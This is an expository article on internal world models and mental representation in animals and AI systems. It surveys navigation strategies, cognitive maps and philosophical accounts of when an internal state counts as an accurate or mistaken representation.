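# Internal World Models as Representations: What Makes Them Accurate or Wrong, in Animals and in AI

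## World models, maps and the ways of finding a route

A world model is an internal structure that stands in for an agent's surroundings and supports prediction or planning. The agent may be an animal, a person or an artificial system such as a robot. Psychologists and neuroscientists use world models to explain how animals reach food or shelter by paths they have never taken. Engineers build them into machines so that the machines can simulate an action before taking it. People in all these fields describe world models as representations and call them accurate or wrong, as they would a street map. Philosophers of mind have long disputed what would justify this description, because a map in a rat's brain, unlike a street map, has no mapmaker or reader.

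### Craik's small-scale model

The modern idea of a world model comes from the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he suggested that an organism may carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. Such an organism could compare actions without taking them and deal with a danger before meeting it.

Craik broke prediction into three steps. Translation turns an outside process into symbols, which may be words, numbers, the positions of gears in a machine, or patterns of activity in nerves. Inference, which in a machine is just mechanical operation, derives other symbols from these. Retranslation relates the resulting symbols back to the world, as when a builder follows a design or an observer notices that a predicted event has happened. By following these steps, an engineer can learn whether a bridge will hold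 a train without building it first.

Craik defined a model of a process as a physical system with a "similar relation-structure", meaning that it works in the same way as the process in the respects that matter at the time. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It adds together oscillations of various frequencies, and the sum follows the rise and fall of the water at a given place. Craik also held that any working model is a kind of analogy and must break down somewhere, because it either has properties that the original lacks or lacks properties that the original has. If he was right, no model is flawless, so an account of what makes a model wrong needs more than some difference between the model and the world.

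Early AI researchers wrote their models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, used a built-in model of blocks on a table to answer questions about them. But handmade models could not cope with more realistic settings, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model", since a robot can look again instead of consulting an internal copy. Machine learning revived the idea of internal models because a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connections, can form one from its training without anyone writing it by hand.

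### What "world model" covers in AI

The revival left the term "world model" with several meanings. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li counts it among the "most overloaded terms in AI today" (Fortune, 2026). According to *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one effect is that results are not comparable. A researcher in computer vision may judge a world model by how realistic its images look, while one in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial, error and reward) may judge it by whether it helps with a task.

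A world model may have two parts: a state encoding, which represents how things are now, and a transition model, which predicts what will follow if the agent takes a given action. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, illustrate the state encoding with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room in all its detail, and the world model is a floor plan with the robot's position on it, which is enough to determine how the robot moves. Their definition deliberately leaves out the effects of actions. The transition model, which covers those effects, is usually written as a probability distribution p(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Chu and colleagues treat the transition model as the core of a world model.

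A system can be good at representing its current situation and bad at predicting what will happen next, or the reverse. The vacuum cleaner might locate itself correctly but be unable to work out where a left turn would take it, or it might predict the result of a left turn from any starting point but have its own location wrong. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) distinguishes failures of perception, in which the system represents the present incorrectly, from failures of prediction, in which it lacks the knowledge of how the world works that it needs to extrapolate from the present.

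Researchers also disagree over the term partly because they want models for different purposes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds that some mainly want a system to understand the present situation, and value prediction as a way of training it to do so, while others want the forecasts themselves. The team also objects to a popular classification, which it credits to Fei-Fei Li, of world models into renderers (which produce images), simulators (which predict states) and planners (which propose actions). A single internal model could produce all three outputs, so classifying systems by output doesn't settle whether they represent their surroundings, which depends on what is inside them.

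In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) also distinguishes explicit from implicit world models. An explicit model is a separate component built to predict. The best-known example is David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They first trained a large network to model an agent's environment, then trained a small controller that used the network to perform a task. In the typical design Oh describes, an encoder compresses the current observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers. A memory keeps track of what the agent has seen and done so far. From that memory, a dynamics component predicts the next list of numbers, which a decoder can turn back into an image. By using each prediction as the starting point for the next, the system can produce a sequence of future states, called a rollout, without new observations.

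An implicit model is predictive information that can be recovered from a system whose designers did not build in a model. Large language models, which learn to predict text, are prominent candidates for having one. Li and colleagues observe that designers decide where an explicit model is located. But investigators have to search for an implicit model, and good performance does not guarantee that there is one to find. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

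With either sort of model, the agent still needs a policy, the rule by which it chooses actions given its observations and its goal. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes the policy as π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. One reason to keep the policy and the model separate, which Oh stresses, is that the agent can use the same model when its goal changes, without relearning how its surroundings respond to its actions.

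### Vehicle, content and target

A paper map is also independent of any one goal, and it illustrates three other notions. Suppose a visitor arrives in a town with a map. The vehicle is the physical thing that does the representing, in this case paper and ink. The content is how the map depicts things as being, for instance that a street joins the station to the market square. The target is the part of the world she is using the map to represent on this occasion, which is the town around her.

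A map's vehicle, content and target can vary separately. A phone screen may carry the same content as a paper map in a different vehicle. If a visitor brings the map of the next town by mistake, its content is unchanged, but she has applied it to a target that it does not fit, and it will mislead her however careful the surveyors were. Accuracy is the degree to which content fits target. A map misrepresents its target when it depicts the target as being some way it is not. The map contains no policy, so two visitors with identical copies will walk in different directions if one wants the market and the other wants the river.

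Williams (2018), in *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a thesis that develops Craik's proposal, recommends using public representations, such as maps, as the guide to mental ones. On this view, an internal structure is a mental representation if it functions for the organism much as a map or scale model functions for its user. The structure would be something like a pattern of neural activity in a brain, or the numbers a trained network computes internally. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, start from a similarly broad notion. They take a representation to be an internal state that has content, or stands in for something, whether part of the environment or something that doesn't exist, like an imagined unicorn. They find that neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers differ over how much more to require, and they do not expect a single definition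 to satisfy everyone.

Paper maps are an imperfect comparison because they depend on people to make and interpret them. Surveyors gave the visitor's map its content by following conventions she knows, and she decides which town to use it on. An ant or a neural network has no surveyor or reader, so the content and target of its internal map must come from how the map formed, what the rest of the system does with it, or some relation between the map and the world.

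### Four ways of reaching a goal

Some animals and machines reliably get where they are going without a map. For example, an animal might have two feeding places, P, 30 metres east of its nest, and Q, 40 metres north of it. It has often walked between the nest and each feeding place, but never directly between P and Q. One day it finds no food at P and sets off for Q. The direct route is 50 metres long, while the route through the nest is 70. Whether and how the animal can find the direct route depends on how it navigates.

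An animal might follow a beacon, heading for something it can perceive at the goal. If it can see a tall tree at Q from P, it will walk straight there, even if it has never travelled that line before. An onlooker would see a new shortcut, but the animal needs only to recognise the tree and approach it, without knowing how P and Q lie in relation to each other. If a hill hid the tree, the animal would no longer take the shortcut.

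It might instead have learned a chain of turns, each prompted by a cue along the way, that takes it from P back to the nest, then right, then on to Q. An animal that relies on this alone will always walk the 70 metres. Following a scent trail is similar and has much the same limits. The only shortcut it allows is cutting out loops. *Functional Considerations in Animal Navigation* explains that an animal that can detect small differences in the strength of its own trail can do this by taking the stronger-smelling branch wherever the trail crosses itself, but only when travelling in the direction in which it laid the trail.

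Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. The animal senses how far and in what direction it has moved, using sources such as the balance organs of the inner ear, the movement of its limbs and the flow of the scene past its eyes, and keeps a running total. If it ends up 30 metres east and 40 metres north of its starting point, the total gives a direct line of 50 metres back, whatever detours it took. The animal can therefore take a shortcut it may never have walked before, but only to the place where the count began. Errors also stay in the total, so an animal that misjudges its heading by five degrees over a straight 100 metres will be about 9 metres out.

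A cognitive map is an internal structure that relates places to one another independently of any single route. An animal that has one can work out the way from P to Q even if every trip it ever made began or ended at the nest. Using a cognitive map is the only one of the four methods that can produce a new shortcut between any two known places when the goal is out of sight.

The boundary between path integration and a map is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Suppose the animal has stored its earlier total for Q (40 metres north of the nest) and is now at P (30 metres east of the nest). Subtracting its present total from the stored one gives the direct route from P to Q, 30 metres west and 40 metres north. An animal that stores several places in this way already has a record that relates them to one another. *Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals* proposes that maps arise in this way.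 On this hypothesis, the animal perceives the direction and distance of features of the terrain, combines these with its own position from path integration, and so records all the features in one coordinate system.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a cognitive map. Bennett (1996), in *Do animals have cognitive maps?*, found two main definitions in use. One, which goes back to Edward Tolman's work on rats in mazes, requires a memory of landmarks powerful enough to allow new shortcuts. The other, from Randy Gallistel, counts any representation of space that an animal holds, so even a bare running total might qualify, if it is a representation. Bennett argued that no experiment had yet conclusively shown that any animal has a map in Tolman's sense, because simpler explanations of the shortcuts were always possible. For instance, the animal might have been heading for a landmark that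 it recognised from a new angle, or the path might not have been new to it.

Neuroscientists have found cells that may carry such a map, and *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* (2022) describes the main candidates. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is also important for memory. Each fires mainly when the animal is at a particular location. As a rat runs through a maze, one place cell fires at the start, another at the first fork and another at the second. Grid cells lie in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, and each fires at many locations that form a regular lattice across the floor. Other cells respond to the direction of the animal's head or to its distance from a wall. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed in 1978 that the hippocampus holds the brain's cognitive map. The proposal remains influential but disputed, partly because some hippocampal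 cells seem to register time as well as place. An experimenter can tell where the rat is from the firing of a place cell, but it takes separate evidence to show that the rat uses this firing to find its way.

### A town with six junctions

In an invented example, a town has six junctions in two rows, and its only streets form a ring: A–B, B–C, C–F, F–E, E–D and D–A.

```
A --- B --- C
|           |
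D --- E --- F
```

An agent finds its way around this town with an internal map. The map shows all six junctions and all six streets, but also a seventh street, from B to E, that does not exist.

```
A --- B --- C
|     |     |
D --- E --- F
```

The agent could be a rat, a person or a robot. Its sense of which junction it has reached is a state encoding. The streets on the map work as a transition model because they determine where the agent expects to arrive when it leaves a junction in a given direction. The map wrongly predicts that an agent leaving B towards E will reach E. A navigator that had only learned a sequence of turns could not make this mistake, because it would need a map to infer a new shortcut, whether or not the shortcut exists.

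It seems natural to say that the agent's map represents the town and gets part of it wrong, but both claims need defending. The map is only a pattern of neural activity or a set of numbers in a computer, and many such patterns and numbers represent nothing. Another town may also have exactly the seven streets that the map shows, so we need to explain why it is a faulty map of this town rather than a perfect map of the other.

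## When an internal state counts as a representation

A rat's place cells carry information about its position. Whether they also represent its position depends on what representation requires. Baker and colleagues sort scientists' and philosophers' answers into three levels. At the information level, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. At the usability level, the state must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format that other parts of the system could use. At the use level, the state must affect what the system does. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research.

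### Information, usability and use

A state r carries information about a feature x of the world when the two are statistically dependent, so that learning r changes how likely each value of x is. If this is enough for representation, a person's heart rate represents how excited she is, and green leaves represent past sunlight. Machine learning researchers often use the term this way, calling the activity in any layer of a neural network a representation of the input simply because it is a function of the input.

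A standard that requires only reliable dependence on the world leaves no room for error. Baker and colleagues compare someone with normal sight to someone wearing prism glasses, which flip the image entering her eyes. At first she reaches left for objects on her right. We would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where things are, yet her visual states depend on the positions of objects just as reliably as the other person's do.

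Suppose an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and each person's visual system has two states, L and R. Without the glasses, L occurs when the object is on the left and R when it is on the right. The glasses reverse this pairing. In both cases, the state carries one bit of information about the object's location. Relabeling the values of r one to one doesn't change the mutual information I(x; r), the standard measure of how much r reveals about x, so no measure of this kind can distinguish the person who sees correctly from the person who does not. Likewise, if an agent in the six-junction town always had its "B" state at E and its "E" state at B, an experimenter could still work out its location perfectly from its state.

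The information level also doesn't determine exactly what a state represents. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Their firing correlates with edges in the image, object boundaries and surface texture, so at this level they represent all three.

At the usability level, whether information is useful is separate from whether its format makes it easy to extract. The retina's output contains the information needed to recognise an object, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. The texture of a maze's walls might be easy to read from a rat's brain activity without helping the rat find food. Researchers usually test for a usable format with a probe, a small separate model trained to read a property of the world from a network's internal activity. They keep the probe simple because they assume the next stage of the brain or network could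 then do the same calculation.

A state that has a function can perform it badly. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds to certain outlets exactly as it does to faces, it accurately represents "face or outlet" at the information level. But if its function is to pick out other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. The researcher has to decide what the function is, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the usability level offers no way to settle disagreements about that.

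The use level requires evidence of cause and effect. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is moving, many of its neurons carry information about direction. Neuroscientists say that one area, MT, represents motion because experimenters have changed the monkey's decisions by intervening on it. At this level, a state misrepresents when its effects would have suited a different situation, as when a state that would normally guide a hand to an object makes it close on nothing. The reaching error with prism glasses may also have a different diagnosis on this view. The wearer's visual system still holds good information about where the object is, and the fault may lie in how the rest of her brain uses that information to reach.

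Showing that a state has effects doesn't reveal what it represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and triggers the snap at prey, but they still argue over whether it represents something closer to "frog food" or to "small moving object". The use level also leaves out states that will matter only later, such as the memory of a foreign phrase learned by sound before its meaning.

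Calling a world model accurate requires evidence at the usability level or above, since accuracy means little where error is impossible. Explaining a rat's shortcut by its map requires evidence at the use level, which published work often lacks. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when they thought about representations and which level they published at. Some published at a less demanding level than the one they had in mind, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that "represents" in a published paper may mean less than its author believes.

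### Ramsey's job description challenge

Even the use level may be too broad. The position of a gun's firing pin carries information about the trigger, because the trigger is more likely to have been pulled if the pin is touching the cartridge. Gunsmiths include the pin because of this connection, and the gun depends on it to fire. Yet hardly anyone would say that the pin represents the trigger. This example, from Facchin's *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, illustrates a problem that the philosopher William Ramsey raised in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007).

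Under Ramsey's job description challenge, anyone who posits an internal representation must explain what the state does that makes it a representation, just as a biologist who calls the heart a pump can explain how it pumps. A theory of what the state is about isn't enough, because on some such theories a gun's firing pin could have content and still be only a link in a causal chain.

Ramsey thought many states that scientists call representations fail the challenge. His main target was the receptor, or indicator, a state that reliably occurs when some outside condition does. A thermostat's bimetallic strip is an indicator, and so is a neuron that fires when a certain shape comes into view. Warmth bends the strip, which opens a switch, and that fully explains how the thermostat works. If calling the strip a representation of the temperature adds nothing to this explanation, and the same is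 true of the neuron, then the word doesn't help explain minds. But if the strip does count as a representation, so does nearly everything that responds reliably to its surroundings.

One can meet the challenge with the analogy Williams recommends, by showing that the internal state works much like a street map.

### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, turned this analogy into four conditions. He illustrated them with a toy car, which he took from Ramsey, who got it from Robert Cummins. The car has to drive through an S-shaped track without touching the walls. It has an S-shaped groove inside, and a rudder slides along the groove as the car moves forward. The rudder turns the steering wheel, so the car turns left and right where the track does.

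The first condition is structural resemblance, which means that relations among the parts of the vehicle (here the groove, not the car) must mirror relations among the parts of the target (the track). The resemblance can be partial, but it has to contribute to the car's success. If someone bends the groove into another shape, the car will crash, and any complete explanation of its success must mention the match between groove and track.

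The second is action guidance. Some component, which Gładziejewski calls the consumer, must rely on the vehicle to do its job. In the car, the consumer is the steering wheel. It has to move in a way that suits the track, but its only contact is with the groove, through the rudder. A consumer of this kind does not need to understand the vehicle it relies on.

These two conditions alone would include things that don't represent anything, such as a key, which opens a door only if its shape matches the lock. Gładziejewski therefore added decouplability, which means that the vehicle can guide action without causal contact with its target. In weak decoupling, the vehicle and consumer have no contact with the target, though the system as a whole may. The toy car is weakly decoupled, since its groove is useful only while the car is on the track. In strong decoupling, the whole system is out of contact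 with the target. For example, a more elaborate car could carry a miniature of itself and a miniature track, try several grooves on the miniature car, and choose the best before setting off.

His last condition is error detection, which means the system must be able to register that its representation is wrong. It can't compare the groove with the track directly, but it can register that its actions are failing. The car might count its bumps against the walls and go back to the miniature after a certain number. Or it might predict what its distance sensors should read at each point and stop when the actual readings differ too much.

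Gładziejewski argued that anything meeting all four conditions works enough like a map to count as a representation. He didn't offer them as a definition, so something that misses one might still qualify on other grounds. He thought few theories in cognitive science describe anything that meets all four. Rick Grush's emulation theory is one that does. It holds that the brain runs a model of the body and its surroundings to predict the feedback from a movement.

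Error detection is the hardest condition to justify. Facchin points out that a failed action does not show what went wrong. A visitor who gets lost may have an inaccurate map, or an accurate map of a different town. A system that registers only the failure has therefore not yet detected that its representation is inaccurate.

The table applies the four conditions to five cases.

| Case | Structural resemblance | Action guidance | Decouplability | Error detection |
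|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat strip | Disputed: its states have the same order as temperatures, but the thermostat may not rely on that order | Yes: it switches the heating | No: it must be in contact with the room's air | No |
| Heart rate that tracks excitement | Slight: a faster pulse goes with more excitement | No: the pulse moves blood, and nothing in this example consults it as a sign of excitement | No | No: a pulse raised by climbing stairs sets off no correction |
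| Path integrator | Yes: differences between totals match distances and directions between places | Yes: it sets the course home | Partly: it works with home out of sight, but needs the animal's actual movements to update it | Not alone: the animal needs a landmark, or must fail to find home |
| Satnav | Yes: its stored network matches the roads | Yes: a route planner uses it, and so does the driver | Yes: it can plan a trip in a distant city | Limited: it registers that the car has left the route, but may not distinguish a wrong turn from a new road |
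| Robot that builds and consults a map | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can compare routes before moving | Yes, if it checks predicted sensor readings against real ones and revises the map |

Of these cases, the mapping robot most clearly meets the conditions and the heart rate most clearly fails them. The path integrator has a mixed result, and because the conditions are only jointly sufficient, this leaves open whether it counts as a representation. The satnav does well even though people made its map and gave it its content, because the conditions cover what it takes to work as a representation, not where the content comes from.

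The agent in the six-junction town could meet all four conditions. Its map lets it compare routes before it moves. The false street on the map makes it expect to get from B to E in one step, when the real route takes three. If it sets off, finds a wall and deletes the street from its map, it has detected and corrected an error.

### Robots that look instead of remembering

Some researchers doubt that explaining intelligent behaviour requires internal representations. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued from the success of his own robots, which moved around cluttered rooms using layers of simple connections between sensing and action, with no central map. He added that a robot that can sense the current state of the world gains nothing from a model, which takes effort to build and can become outdated. He concluded that models get in the way, at least for simple intelligence.

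Other robots support his first premise. Facchin describes the DidaBots, 1990s robots that gather scattered cubes into clusters. Their sensors face sideways, so a robot that meets a cube head-on doesn't detect it and pushes it along. When the robot senses another cube to one side, it turns away and leaves the first cube near the second. The room gradually becomes tidy, although no robot records where the cubes are or what a cluster is. Orderly behaviour alone is therefore poor evidence of a world model.

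The weak premise in Brooks's argument is that the robot can look at what it needs to know about. Baker and colleagues note that some abilities involve things that are distant, abstract or non-existent, and that philosophers call these abilities "representation-hungry". An animal at P, with a hill between it and Q, can't see which way to go, and it can't sense both of two possible routes before taking either. Brooks's argument works best for agents whose goals depend on what is in front of them. Theorists have also argued against extending it to more capable agents, offering a proof that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment.

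### The steam governor

Tim van Gelder made a related argument in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), about a device that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, partly closing the valve that lets in steam. When it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

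The angle of the arms seems to represent the engine's speed. Van Gelder denied this, partly because representation takes more than correlation, and here even the correlation is imperfect. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω is the engine's speed, the arms move according to

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

where n depends on the gearing, l is the length of the arms, g is gravity and r measures friction. When the engine runs steadily, the arms are still and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l n²ω²), which gives one raised angle for each speed that is high enough to lift the arms. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind, and the same angle can occur at different speeds.

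Van Gelder's second premise was that the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine continuously determine each other. No part measures the speed, stores the result and passes it to another part that decides what to do. His third premise was that the equations for the arms and the engine fully explain how the governor works, so calling the angle a representation adds nothing to the explanation. He suggested that cognition might work this way too.

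In 1998 the philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle of the governor's arms does stand in for the engine's speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve uses that information. This is reasonable at the use level, where the lag looks like a small inaccuracy. On Gładziejewski's conditions, though, van Gelder is right that the angle is not a representation, because the arms regulate nothing once they are disconnected from the engine. A defender of internal maps can accept this and still dispute how much of cognition resembles a governor. Steering towards a visible tree might resemble one, but choosing between two routes before setting out does not, because neither route is yet acting on the traveller.

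### Maps and indicators

Facchin accepts Ramsey's challenge but denies that Gładziejewski has met it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Indicators fail the job description challenge.
2. Some indicators meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions.
3. So meeting the four conditions is not enough to pass the challenge.

Facchin mostly defends the second premise. Suppose a thermostat strip has one state for each of three temperatures, and someone rearranges the states so that the strip's length no longer increases with the room's temperature. The thermostat will still work if each state triggers the right response. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski inferred in 2017 that indicators don't depend on structural resemblance. Facchin replies that they depend on resemblance over time. If the room goes from cold to mild, the strip must go from its "cold" state to its "mild" state. If the strip goes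 to its "hot" state instead, the thermostat malfunctions. He argues that every indicator needs a match of this kind.

For decoupling, Facchin cites a robot that noisy activity in one of its touch units sets spinning in search of a target it can't sense. For error detection, he cites a robot that compares the input it receives with the input that the rest of its network predicts. He also invents a device that meets all four conditions. It is a smoke detector on the ceiling of a building where fires leave heavy fumes near the floor, out of its reach. A capacitor in the detector charges while there is smoke and keeps the alarm ringing afterwards. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so the charge corresponds to the amount of fumes without any contact with them. A timer and a heat sensor cut off the alarm if no heat follows the smoke, which corrects false detections. But Facchin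 says the capacitor is only acting as a battery.

One could accept Facchin's examples and conclude that these indicators are representations. Representations still would not be everywhere, because an ordinary thermostat would fail on decoupling and error detection. Facchin objects that the extra circuit can't have turned the capacitor into a representation, because the capacitor works exactly as it did before. This is a good objection to relying on error detection, but it gives less reason to think that maps and capacitors do the same job. The capacitor's charge corresponds to one quantity and controls how long one alarm rings. The map of the six-junction town provides a route for each of 30 combinations of start and goal, including journeys the agent has never made, because the agent can join streets together. Facchin has shown that Gładziejewski's conditions are too loose to capture this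 difference, but not that every tighter condition would fail too. He is sceptical of adding a fifth condition because so few theories meet the existing four.

In *Structural and Indicator Representations* (2020), Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that structural representations differ from indicators only in degree. On their view, an indicator's states mirror relations in the world, as when a lower float in a fuel gauge goes with an emptier tank. Mirroring relations is also what makes a map a structural representation. A map mirrors more relations, but Nirshberg and Shapiro see no point at which this becomes a difference in kind, so they conclude that either both should count as representations or neither should.

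That conclusion doesn't settle whether fuel gauges and cognitive maps are representations. Someone who is sure that fuel gauges represent nothing will doubt that cognitive maps do, while someone who is sure that cognitive maps are representations will start to take fuel gauges seriously. A difference of degree can also be large. A float and a street map differ enormously in how many relations a system can use and how far from the target it can use them. A graded view fits the mixed results in the table, but it may leave cases like the path integrator without a definite answer.

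### Who reads the map?

Neuroscientists who accept that the brain contains maps face a different worry, set out by Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*. The title comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who remarked that a recipe for a cake can't list a cake among its ingredients, not even a small one. Their argument against the cognitive map comes down to four steps:

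1. A map guides behaviour only if something reads it.
2. Reading a map and planning from it is the very ability that scientists want the cognitive map to explain.
3. If an inner reader does this, its own ability needs the same explanation, and so on without end.
4. If only the scientist reads the map, from recordings of brain activity, it does nothing for the animal.

To support the last step, they imagine a brick in an outside wall. Its temperature and moisture correlate with the weather, so a scientist could infer the weather from them, but nobody would conclude that the brick represents the weather. They think correlations between brain recordings and the layout of a maze likewise don't prove that the brain represents the maze.

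The third step fails if the reader can be simple enough. The toy car's steering wheel follows a groove without understanding tracks, and a reader that plans routes can be almost as simple. Suppose a mechanism has to find the way to E in the six-junction town. E gets the mark 0, every junction joined to E gets 1, every unmarked junction joined to a 1 gets 2, and so on until all are marked. From any starting point, the agent then keeps moving to a neighbouring junction with a lower number. On the agent's faulty map, B gets a 1 because of the false street, so the agent heads straight for E and meets a wall. The mechanism only copies marks and compares numbers, so it needs no smaller navigator inside it.

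Such a program shows that a machine whose workings are known can avoid the regress. Guest and Martin would warn against concluding more, because a program that gives the right output need not work as the brain does. Scientists would still have to find out how the brain aligns its map with landmarks and uses it to plan a route, and Guest and Martin maintain that nobody has yet done so. They object to the cognitive map as neuroscientists now use it, often as little more than another name for navigation or for the hippocampus. They allow that researchers could rebuild it as a real theory by specifying the vehicle and the operations on it, so their objection doesn't imply that cognitive maps can explain nothing.

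### Models defined by content

Gładziejewski's conditions tie being map-like to format, meaning how the vehicle's parts relate to one another. In *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2021), Patrick Butlin questions this for models in particular. On his view, something is a model because of what it represents, regardless of how it encodes that content.

The agent's map of the town could be a diagram of seven lines joining six dots, or a list of 14 entries, one for each direction along each street, such as "leaving B towards E leads to E". Both contain the same predictions, including the false one. An engineer would call either a transition model, whatever its format, which fits Butlin's view. A photograph of junction B preserves more of the junction's spatial layout than the list does, but contains no prediction about where any action leads.

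A defender of structural resemblance can answer that the list has the right structure too. Its entries link six names in the same pattern as the diagram links six dots, and a mechanism that follows the entries uses that pattern. If so, the list is a weaker counterexample than it looks, although "format" then covers far more than visible layout. Butlin's view doesn't stretch the term, but it first needs an account of content. The name "B" is only a mark, and the list models this town only if something connects that mark to one junction here rather than one somewhere else.

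## What fixes the part of the world a model is about

A mark on an internal map might get its meaning from its position in a pattern. Each of the six marks on the agent's map would then stand for whichever junction has the same position among the streets as the mark has among the lines. This idea suits brains and neural networks because nobody has to label the marks. But the same pattern can match many different things, so a match alone doesn't settle what the map is about, and the map can't be wrong unless something settles that.

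### Structural correspondence

A structural correspondence is a mapping from internal states to things in the world under which relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines it formally. Let V be a relation among some vehicles v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, and let H be a relation among some things in the world. V corresponds to H if and only if some function f pairs each vehicle with one of the things, leaves none of the things out, and satisfies this condition for every pair of vehicles:

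V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

Two vehicles stand in relation V exactly when the things paired with them stand in relation H. For the town, V could be "joined by a line" and H could be "joined by a street". V and H can be very different relations. In a brain, for example, V might be the tendency of one neuron to fire just after another.

Suppose the agent has a perfect map of the town, with six dots in a ring. The function f could pair each dot with the junction we would expect. It could also shift every pairing one street round the ring, so that the dot meant for A goes with B, and so on. Every line would still match a street. There are six such rotations, counting the one that moves nothing, and the mirror image of each also works. The map therefore fits the town in 12 ways. Each dot is paired with each junction in two of them, so the pattern of streets does not narrow down which junction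 a dot stands for.

Extra structure leaves fewer possible pairings. If the junctions form an evenly spaced grid and the map also preserves the distances between them, only four of the 12 pairings remain. Most real places are less regular than this town, so a detailed map of a real place might fit it in only one way.

With the false street put back, the map has seven lines but the town has only six streets, so no pairing gives an exact match. Twelve pairings match all but one line to a street. The unmatched line falsely joins B to E in four of them, A to F in another four, and C to D in the last four, so the pattern doesn't determine which mistake the map makes. If a map were about whatever it matched best, this one would be about any town that has all seven streets.

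### Newman's objection

These counts assume that "joined by a line" is the relation that matters on the map. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that we learn very little from a correspondence if any relation is allowed. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that this would be hardly any knowledge at all, because any collection of things can be given any structure compatible with the number of things in it. In mathematics a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, so we can always choose pairs that produce the structure we want.

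Any six pebbles on a beach can mirror the street connections of a town with six junctions. If each pebble is paired with a junction, and two pebbles count as "related" when their junctions share a street, the relations among the pebbles match the connections among the junctions. This holds for all 720 possible pairings. Shea's example is the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London, which already corresponded, in this sense, to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. The Survey of India was still a major achievement, because it produced sheets of paper on which people could see and use the distances.

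One possible reply to Newman's argument is to allow only natural relations, such as distance or causation. Shea thinks that requiring natural relations in both the model and the world would exclude too much, and that any restriction needs a justification.

The problem also affects claims about large AI models. The "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is that such models develop increasingly similar internal geometries because they are all approaching the structure of a single reality. The evidence comes from comparing which inputs different models treat as similar. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that two models could agree perfectly on this even if nothing determined what either one represents. They also cite a follow-up study in which many of the reported similarities disappeared after the researchers corrected for the greater number of chance matches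 in larger models.

### Exploited correspondences

Shea's restriction depends on what the system can use. A correspondence is exploitable if the system's processing responds systematically to the relation V, and if the things in the world and the relation H matter to its tasks. It is exploited if it also explains the system's success at those tasks. Shea requires this explanation to be "unmediated", so a correspondence with one thing doesn't count if it explains the success only because that thing corresponds to something else.

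Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. One can define a relation among the three calls that mirrors how high off the ground each predator is usually found. But a monkey doesn't use this correspondence, because it responds to each call separately and never compares them. Differences between honeybee dances mirror differences between the directions of nectar, which makes it more plausible that bees use the correspondence. Shea denies that they do, since a bee decides where to fly from one dance without comparing it with others. The calls and dances can still represent predators and nectar, but through correlation.

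The rat's place cells are Shea's main example of an exploited correspondence. The map-like relation between them is co-activation, in which cells for nearby places tend to activate each other. The cells' sensitivity to location doesn't by itself make them a map, and cells for neighbouring places aren't next to each other in the hippocampus. While a rat rests, its place cells often fire in sequences that retrace routes it has taken. Before it sets off, they may fire in a sequence that leads to a place where it expects food.

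For simplicity, Shea supposes that the rat runs through several sequences in this way and follows the shortest. V is then co-activation and H is closeness in space. The rat's processing responds to co-activation, because the firing of one cell triggers the next. Closeness matters to the rat because it needs short routes to food. The match between the two explains how the rat finds an efficient route from many starting points. Shea concludes that the co-activation of two cells represents their places as close together. If two cells trigger each other but their places are far apart, the rat's map is wrong.

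The problem of the 12 pairings also doesn't arise for the rat. A rotated pairing would preserve the pattern of links but match cells with places where they don't fire. Correlation therefore fixes which place a cell stands for, and correspondence fixes what a link between two cells represents about their places. Shea allows that a new cell that isn't itself sensitive to location could stand for a place because of its links alone, like an unlabelled dot on a map whose other dots have names.

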